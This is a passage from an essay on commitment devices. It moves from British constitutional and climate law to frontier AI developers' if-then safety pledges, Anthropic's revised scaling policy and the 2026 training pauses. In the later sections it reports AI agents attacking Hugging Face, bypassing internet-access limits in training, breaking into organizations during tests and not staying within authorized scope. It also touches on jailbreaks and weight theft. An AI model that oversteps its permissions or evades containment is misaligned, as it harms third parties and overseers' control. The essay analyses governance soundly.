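The second premise leaves out cases like Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, in which the government needed a binding rule although nothing had impaired its judgment. The earlier and later governments want the same thing, so the rule does not favor one side of a disagreement. Waldron's objection is therefore strong when people want to drop a law because they have new evidence or different values, but weak when they want to escape a burden they foresaw and accepted. In practice, these reasons are usually mixed, and politicians have a strong incentive to cite new evidence or values when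 they want to escape the burden.

Schauer, writing in the *William and Mary Law Review*, thinks politicians are highly unlikely to set aside policies they believe are sound for the sake of less obvious and less immediate goals. He sees this as a possible reason to give courts the last word. Waldron would reply that judges disagree about the same questions and also settle them by majority vote.

### What makes a law last

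If a legislature can repeal a law, whether it does depends on how hard repeal is and who would resist it. A veto point is an institution that must agree before a law can change. Suppose that after each of five elections there is a 50 percent chance that a majority in a country's only legislative chamber wants to repeal a certain law. The law then has about a 3 percent chance of surviving all five. If repeal needs the agreement of three institutions, each with an independent 50 percent chance of wanting it, the law's chance of surviving rises to about 51 percent. But if one party tends to win all three, that chance falls towards 3 percent. Britain has few veto points, since the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year.

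Veto points protect bad laws as well as good ones, and they make a law as hard to update as to weaken.

A legislature can also delegate decisions to an independent body, as governments do with central banks. Later politicians can abolish the body or ignore it, but they have to do so in public. Cutting its staff or the programs it oversees attracts less attention.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied a third source of durability by following American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower tax rates. Few people had organized their businesses around a simple tax code, and Congress soon raised rates and added new exemptions. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted much better. New airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks or went bankrupt, and Congress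 closed the agency that had set fares, so there was soon no old industry left to restore. Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last when it breaks up the groups that opposed it and leads others to make investments that depend on it.

### England after 1688

A famous historical argument combines veto points with dependent groups. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained why people became willing to lend large sums to the English government. Before 1688 the Crown was an unreliable borrower. Kings demanded forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his bankers. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans. Parliament included many lenders and other wealthy people who would lose from a default.

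North and Weingast's main evidence is that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and that the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s.

Later work has weakened the evidence on interest rates. Gregory Clark (1996) found no break around 1688 in the returns on private assets such as farmland between 1540 and 1800, although safer property rights should have lowered those returns. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the British government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, and rose and fell mainly with wars. If the new institutions had made the government's promises credible by themselves, those costs would probably have fallen sooner.

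David Stasavage's explanation for the delay is that Parliament could have defaulted as easily as a king, so its veto became valuable to lenders once people who shared their interests reliably held it. Government creditors were well represented among the Whigs and less so among the Tories, and he found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs were in control. The growth of the debt still suggests that something important changed after 1688, but war and new financial methods also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the growth was due to the constitution.

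### The Fixed-term Parliaments Act

British prime ministers could traditionally call an election when it suited them. In 2010 the Conservatives formed a coalition with the smaller Liberal Democrats, who feared that David Cameron would end it as soon as the polls favored his party. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections for every fifth May. An election could be held earlier only if two thirds of all MPs (434 of 650) voted for it, or if the Commons passed a motion of no confidence and then failed to support a new government within 14 days.

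The coalition lasted its full five years. But in 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election, and MPs agreed by 522 votes to 13. The two-thirds rule was meant to give the opposition a veto, but opposition parties find it embarrassing to oppose an election.

In autumn 2019 Boris Johnson, who had no majority, asked the Commons three times for an early election. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required the support of two-thirds of all MPs, or 434 votes, and he never got more than 299. The day after his third defeat, he introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the Act and needed only a simple majority. Labour had dropped its opposition by then, so the bill also passed the two-thirds mark, by 438 votes to 20. Parliament repealed the Act in 2022 and restored the prime minister's power to choose when to call an election.

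The Act's weakness was that bypassing it took fewer votes than following it. It still kept a minority prime minister from calling an election for about eight weeks, when Brexit made the date matter a great deal. It also did what the Liberal Democrats had wanted in 2010, but they fell to eight seats in 2015, and after that no strong group had much to lose from repeal. Holmes's argument is strongest for procedural rules like this one, but it didn't prevent the Act's repeal.

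### The Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008 has lasted longer, although Parliament could repeal it just as easily. Nearly all MPs supported it at the time. It set a target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050, which Theresa May's government raised in 2019 to net zero, meaning that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. To meet the target, the government has to set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance.

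An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget. The government can choose a higher or lower one, according to *Analysis* by the British think tank ECIU, but both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, but it can't fine anyone or force a policy on ministers. Campaigners can go to court, though. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court found that the government's plans for meeting the budgets did not comply with the Act, and ministers had to write new ones.

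According to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on track for the fourth. Emissions in 2025 were 50 percent below their 1990 level. It is hard to tell how much of this the Climate Change Act caused. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where Britain replaced coal with gas and renewables, and the recession that began in 2008 made the early budgets easier to meet.

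The outlook for future targets is worse. Britain has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by at least 68 percent by 2030. The Climate Change Committee estimates that plans it considers credible or only somewhat risky would achieve 60 percent, and that the government has no plan for 17 percent of the cuts still required. For the sixth carbon budget (2033 to 2037), credible or somewhat risky plans cover about three fifths of what is needed. In its latest plan, the government also expects slower cuts from transport and buildings than its predecessor did.

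Weakening the policies under the Act is politically easier than repealing it. The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham's Labour government cut about £3 billion from the energy department's spending in October, and that ministers were expected to reduce the 2030 target for electric car sales. In a recent YouGov poll, only 17 percent of people named the environment as a top issue, whereas in 2019 it had ranked above the economy. The Act's targets did not change over this period.

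Still, the Act forces a decision on a fixed schedule, even when the subject is unpopular. In June 2026 the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed a seventh budget that would cut emissions in 2038 to 2042 by about 87 percent from 1990 levels. The Commons had approved the sixth without a full debate. This time MPs held a recorded vote and approved the budget by 329 to 93, with no Conservative or Reform UK member in favour (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The day before, the Lords had voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget, which did not block it (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026).

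The Conservatives now promise to repeal the Act. Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) records an exchange about Andrew Bowie, a Conservative energy spokesman. A Labour MP read from Bowie's website, where he had called the Act a landmark and said he was proud of Britain's role. Bowie agreed that he now wanted to scrap it. Waldron would presumably see him as someone who had changed his mind, and would ask why the Parliament of 2008 should overrule him. A supporter of the Act might answer that everyone knew in 2008 that the transition would cost money, and that people are now paying those costs. Neither view is obviously wrong. Few people in 2008 expected two sharp rises in fossil fuel prices within four years, and these rises strengthen the case both for using less fossil fuel and for cutting household bills.

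In November 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, required every Conservative candidate at the next election, including sitting MPs, to sign a pledge to support repealing the Act and leaving the European Convention on Human Rights (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). She said it would show the public that the party "can be trusted". The pledge fits Seip's remark, because Badenoch already favors both policies and is binding her colleagues. It probably works more by selecting candidates than by restraining them. Tobias Ellwood, a former minister, has already said that it bars him from standing (Storey, *Tory candidates standing in next general election must pledge to leave ECHR*). Once elected, an MP who signed could still vote against repeal and accept the party's punishment.

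The threat of repeal can weaken the Act before any vote on it. Suppose a company can spend £10 million on a heat pump factory that will bring in £15 million if climate policy stays in place, and nothing otherwise. It will build the factory only if it thinks the policy has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving. If enough companies are doubtful, fewer people will have jobs or money that depend on the policy, and repeal will become easier.

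Many people already have a stake in the UK's Climate Change Act. Beament, in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*, cites an estimate by the Confederation of British Industry's economics consultancy that the net zero economy supported 1.1 million workers. The estimate, made for a report by a think tank that favors climate action, includes jobs such as building electric cars, some of which would exist without the Act. Many renewable energy companies also have long contracts that guarantee them a price for their electricity, and they might fight harder for those contracts than for the Act. Patashnik's theory predicts that the contracts and factories would outlast the carbon budgets if a future government repealed the Act.

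### A law for a fast-moving industry

Parliament can set a carbon budget for 2040 because a tonne of carbon dioxide will have roughly the same effect then as now. AI has no comparable unit. A limit on the computing power used to train a model may do little after a few years, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same hardware. A law meant to last decades would therefore do better to fix a procedure, such as an independent adviser and a deadline by which the legislature must vote on new limits, and leave the limits open. Holmes's argument also supports binding successors to procedures more than to policies. But every scheduled vote gives opponents a chance to loosen the limits, and an AI law would need these votes much more often than every five years.

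An adviser on AI would also need a right to inspect developers, because it would have no equivalent of the published emissions figures that the Climate Change Committee relies on.

It is also unclear who would defend such a law. Climate policy pays people to build things, whereas a restraint on AI mostly prevents accidents, and nobody knows whom those accidents would have harmed. Testing companies and insurers could come to depend on the law, as could developers that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to pay too. These groups would probably be small compared with the companies that would gain from repeal, and testing companies would have a reason to defend their tests even after the tests had become useless.

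Competition makes it harder for governments to bind their successors. The complaint in the Lords' amendment was that the carbon budget would tend to move emissions to countries with dirtier energy. An AI law could face a similar complaint, that it would move training to countries with weaker rules. This might be a bigger problem for AI than for climate, because a company can rent foreign data centers much faster than it can move a steelworks.

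## If-then commitments and the pledge to pause

Frontier developers began writing safety rules for themselves before any law required it. Most of the safety policies they have published since 2023 contain if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay its work if the safeguards are not ready.

### How an if-then commitment works

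Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is about weapons. An AI model might one day be able to replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people who could make them. Karnofsky thought the best models of 2024 probably couldn't do this, and he did not want to impose expensive precautions on models that posed no such risk. His commitment has four parts:

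1. A capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. A test of whether a model has that ability.
3. Required safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it.
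4. A delay. A developer that can't yet provide these safeguards must not release the model, or even store it, until it can.

Both safeguards are necessary. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaking). Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can remove its tendency to refuse altogether.

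The delay usually has to begin before a model reaches the threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer sees warning signs in March, expects its next model to reach the threshold in July, and needs until September to finish the safeguards. It has to delay that model by two months. If it doesn't test until July, it may find that it already has a model it shouldn't be storing.

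People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a commitment like this, and Karnofsky saw that as one of its main advantages. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI's framework sorted dangerous capabilities into four levels, from low to critical, and ruled out further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Each company judged for itself whether its models had reached a threshold.

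### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a unilateral pledge, in September 2023. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

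One of the two ways out of the pledge was to amend the policy. Under the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who implements the policy) propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board but cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

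The other way out was an escape clause. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and worked on the idea with Karnofsky, had recommended such a clause with conditions. A developer would first have to exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

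In Lohmann's model of central banks, an escape clause works if using it carries some penalty, but not too large a one. Telling the government that its product is unsafe would do an AI company great harm, so companies probably wouldn't use METR's clause casually. But a company that can amend its policy never has to use the clause. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act had the same flaw, since bypassing it was easier than following it. Anthropic eventually removed the pledge by amending its policy, without having invoked the escape language.

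### Small changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, which includes four lapses from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late. It changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for so that a model would not cross a threshold unnoticed between tests.

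Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible. But when it revised the policy in October 2024, it relaxed two of the requirements it had missed. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and noted that its methods could not yet provide the safety margin. The company said it had learned that the policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

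The March 2025 revision is harder to call a loosening. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels with separate safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. The only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. A revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time later that month.

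Karnofsky, who moved to Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, says that people in the company had understood the standard differently. Some thought it covered skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting a badly written rule or avoiding one that had become inconvenient. This problem is common when the party bound by a commitment can also edit it.

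### What the pledge achieved

Most of the evidence that the policy changed anything comes from Anthropic and Karnofsky, who both have a stake in the answer. Their best example is protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a weapon. Karnofsky says the researchers prioritized this work largely because of pressure from the policy.

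Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure partners selling the company's models ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, some teams would have done the work and others would not, and the protection would have been weak. He is less sure that this particular risk deserved so much effort.

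The effect on security was more mixed. The company hired and built more, but it concentrated on protecting model weights, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected less exciting improvements. A later disclosure is consistent with that worry. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by November 2026, although Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

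Other companies followed Anthropic's example. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway.

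None of these results required an actual pause. Karnofsky believes the policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic published a report explaining why its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. When someone later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update. If people complied mainly to avoid embarrassment, Anthropic could drop the threat to pause and keep most of the benefit.

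### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. The new policy still lists safeguards for each capability threshold, but the most demanding are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to carry out a shorter list of its own regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic gave three reasons: it could not tell whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

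Two kinds of document now serve much of the pledge's intended purpose. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The company says these are not hard commitments and that it will publicly grade its progress. One goal from February 2026 was to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had joined its bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic expected to need until January 2027 and was only moderately confident of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, whose results it compared with those of bounties run between April and September.

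Finishing early might mean that the goal motivated people, or that it was too easy. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company chose the goal, set the date and wrote the assessment. The savers in John's study in the Philippines set their own penalties and often set them too low, which is a reason to ask whether the company's goal was too easy.

The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It must also report any Roadmap goals it has missed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. In that case, Anthropic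 must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

A Risk Report requires outside review only if it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust can request a review in other cases.

The table compares the two approaches using the five questions asked earlier of any commitment device.

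| | Pledge (2023 to February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | A model reaches a capability threshold | A reporting date, or a significantly more capable model |
| Who judges? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review of some Risk Reports |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation, but there is less to breach |
| Who can amend it? | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |
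| What if rivals are not bound? | Anthropic pauses anyway, unless it uses the escape language | Anthropic need not pause, apart from a few pledges tied to competitors |

### The case for dropping the pledge

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and led the work on the new version. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If one company pauses alone, others carry on and the world is not much safer.
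2. A company that has promised to pause at a threshold, and cannot provide the required safeguards, will be under pressure to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold.
3. For a long time nobody will be able to show that the models are safe or that they are dangerous, so a pause won't persuade others to follow.
4. People work harder toward safeguards they can actually achieve.

He concludes that Anthropic should set achievable goals, report honestly on the remaining risk, and pause only if that looks sensible at the time.

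#### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic's version of this premise is that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity. That matches Game A, in which Y rushes regardless of what X does. But Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, apparently because he doubts that these companies would want even a joint pause.

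One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was more saddened that Karnofsky, like Amodei before him, seemed to be shirking responsibility for what governments do about AI. The objection has some force. A leading developer's opinions affect whether governments regulate, so it can't treat weak regulation as entirely outside its control. But Anthropic's influence is limited, and it could lobby hard for years and still fail.

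Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, thinks a pause would be less damaging than Anthropic suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that America's lead over China is larger than Amodei allows. If so, American companies could slow down together without foreign rivals overtaking them. That lead would not help a company that pauses while its American competitors keep going, the case Karnofsky has in mind.

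Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could also alert others to danger in some circumstances, and he thinks pausing alone may one day be the right choice. In the political climate of early 2026, however, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought a proposal to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

#### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

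By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People in the company generally understood that crossing them would require it to protect its model weights against states. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

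Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold depended heavily on judgment. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case about the risk that its models were pursuing the wrong goals, and the requirements at higher thresholds were much stricter.

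This is probably Karnofsky's strongest premise, but Anthropic could also have responded to it by keeping the pledge and letting somebody else judge whether the threshold had been reached. Karnofsky says Anthropic is moving slowly on outside review because few organizations have both the expertise and enough distance from the company. Many possible reviewers have friends at Anthropic or hope for donations from its staff.

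The new reports probably face the same pressure, since a company about to launch a product has reasons to call it safe even if it has never promised to pause. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomes the added transparency, but its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Amodei's proposal to require risk assessments by law. He has found Anthropic's reports useful and sometimes embarrassing for the company, but thinks that any developer that wanted to game the requirement could do so.

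#### The gray zone between safe and dangerous

Anthropic's efforts to assess the risk of biological weapons illustrate the third premise. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could use a model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

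Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had once expected that a developer would cross a visible line, early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince governments, but he now thinks that expectation was a mistake.

The gray zone weakens the case for a pause as an alarm more than the case for a pause as a precaution, because people are unlikely to follow a company that can't show them the danger. Anthropic's original pledge put the burden of proof on the company, which accepted it in 2025 by adding safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Someone who thinks the possible harm is very large could want the company to do the same at higher levels, even if nobody else is persuaded. Karnofsky would have to answer with his other premises, that a lone pause achieves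 little and has large downsides.

Anthropic still promises to stop, in a sense, because Amodei wrote in parentheses in his November essay that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident that he would notice this and act on it. The promise takes effect only when the people who would have to stop reach that belief themselves, so they could remain unsure and keep building indefinitely without breaking it.

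#### Goals that people can reach

In Karnofsky's account, preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of those for ASL-3. The goals were so far away that staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline stayed distant. He compares this to a five-kilometer race, which he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

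This is what Strotz called consistent planning. On balance, GovAI's researchers would similarly rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

Karnofsky concedes that missing a public goal is a weaker threat than having to stop training. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic replaced a supposedly hard commitment with a soft one. Whether it lost much depends on whether it would ever have paused. Dropping the pledge weakened product teams' reason to finish safeguards on time only if they still believed in it.

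### Whether Anthropic had called the pledge binding

Part of the dispute was about honesty. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, including Oliver Habryka, who runs it, criticized the change. One charge was that Anthropic staff had described the policy to others as binding. Karnofsky accepted part of this. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He wishes the original policy had given that impression less strongly.

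The company probably benefited from the impression. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Some may have joined partly because of the pledge. In the inflation model, a government gains most by breaking a rule that people believe it will follow, and a critic could say Anthropic did the same. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed its rule openly, before it had to pause, and published its reasons. Karnofsky says he wanted to act early partly because abandoning the pledge at the last moment would have set a worse example for other companies.

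He also denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, pointing out that this revision took a year of hard work. A year is a long delay in this industry, but a determined employee still got the revision through with the agreement of the company's leaders, and nobody outside had the power to stop them. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes its documents seriously than that the documents can restrain it.

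Waldron distinguishes between changing one's mind and escaping a foreseen burden. The revision was partly a response to new evidence and partly an escape from a foreseen burden. Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, presents the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws, and the gray zone does seem to have surprised him. But he says he already thought in the early days that protecting weights from states was unachievable if powerful AI came soon, and hoped that companies would start working toward it and "figure something out".

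### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe a policy like this would lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own. Several companies did slow down alone within the year, so it is inaccurate to shorten his claim, as people sometimes do, to "no company will slow down alone."

OpenAI paused work more than once. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Of all the pauses, this one came closest to an if-then commitment in operation, because "critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's own framework. On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused part of its reinforcement learning,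 in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. In July it had found that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI added that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The next pause, in late September, had no end date. After an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would suspend all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had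 not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI gave up training time and a planned product launch, but it is unclear how much money this cost. The August pause in reinforcement learning and the September pause look more like responses to accidents than steps taken to fulfill a pledge. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, regardless of what it has promised.

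Anthropic had accidents too. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no accident prompted it, according to Amodei. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work indefinitely, and the company was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the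 teams that build its models.

The delay covered more than one training run. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, the company had postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further. Research and development continued on a smaller scale.

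Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company would lose less if its rivals were also slowing down, as OpenAI had been in September. Some of the setback will also last beyond January, because the reassigned staff would otherwise have been building models.

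No earlier commitment seems to have required the delay. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but it no longer has to pause merely because safeguards are missing. Amodei calls the company's measures voluntary, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as experiments that Anthropic has not permanently committed to. They include a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses new models to improve later ones.

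Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't show that the policy required a delay.

Karnofsky's narrower prediction has therefore held up fairly well. Apart from OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra, companies slowed down because something had gone wrong or because their leaders chose to, and the stoppages with a known length lasted weeks. Karnofsky had thought meeting the old ASL-4 requirements might require a pause of years.

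His fear that a lone pause would mainly help competitors looks less justified. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening on 30 November, according to Nolan, although purchases by index funds make the rise hard to interpret. Opinion had also shifted since February, after months of incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had completed an $81 billion share offering less than two weeks earlier, the largest on record according to the Associated Press. A company short of money might not have made the same choice, and a pledge to pause would matter most for such a company.

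## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because the pledge bound the company regardless of what its rivals did. A developer that wants to avoid this could promise to pause if its rivals do too. This is a conditional commitment, which binds its maker only if named others act in a stated way.

In Game A of the opening example, X's unilateral pledge left X with a payoff of 1 and Y with a payoff of 4. A conditional pledge can change Y's best choice because it makes X's behavior depend on Y's.

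### Matching a rival

Suppose X binds itself to wait while Y waits and to rush as soon as it sees Y rushing. Y then gets 3 by waiting and 2 by rushing openly, so Y waits.

X needs a commitment device only for its promise to wait if Y waits. X could get 4 instead of 3 by breaking that promise, so Y has to believe that something prevents this. X would carry out its threat to rush if Y rushes anyway, because it would then get 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting.

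Y might also rush in secret. Let *p* be the probability that X detects this in time to match it. Y gets 2 if X does and 4 if not, so its expected payoff from rushing is 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*. Waiting yields 3, so waiting is at least as good as rushing only when *p* is at least 0.5. If an undetected rush were worth 8 instead of 4, perhaps because the first developer to reach some capability could keep its lead, *p* would have to be at least about 0.83.

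False alarms weaken the arrangement too. Suppose Y is waiting, but X wrongly concludes with probability *q* that it is rushing. X then rushes and Y gets 1, so Y's expected payoff from waiting is only 3 − 2*q*. Waiting beats secret rushing only if *p* exceeds *q* by at least 0.5. If X wrongly accuses a careful rival 30 percent of the time, it has to catch a cheating one at least 80 percent of the time. Treating weaker evidence as proof would raise both *p* and *q*, so it might not help.

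A conditional commitment therefore depends on verification, which is how others check that a commitment is being kept. Competitors see a product launch the day it happens, but they usually can't see a training run or how a company uses an unreleased model internally. A developer could match its rivals' release dates fairly reliably, but to match their pace of training it would need inspections or information that the rivals chose to share.

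### Waiting for enough signatures

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute to something if enough other people do the same. If too few sign, nobody owes anything. For example, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding goal.

Suppose X and Y can each sign a pledge to wait that takes effect only if both sign. If Y refuses, X loses nothing by signing, because both rush as they would have done anyway. If Y signs, X gets 3 instead of 2. Neither developer needs to be confident that the other will wait, whereas in Game B each needed to be at least two-thirds sure. The pledge removes only the risk of signing, however, and once it is in force, each developer in Game A can still gain by secretly breaking it.

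With more than two developers, the number of signatures required for a commitment to take effect also matters. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that waits lowers its own payoff by 2 but raises each of the five developers' payoffs by 1, because a disaster becomes less likely. If all five wait, each gets 5 − 2 = 3, but a developer that waits alone gets 1 − 2 = −1.

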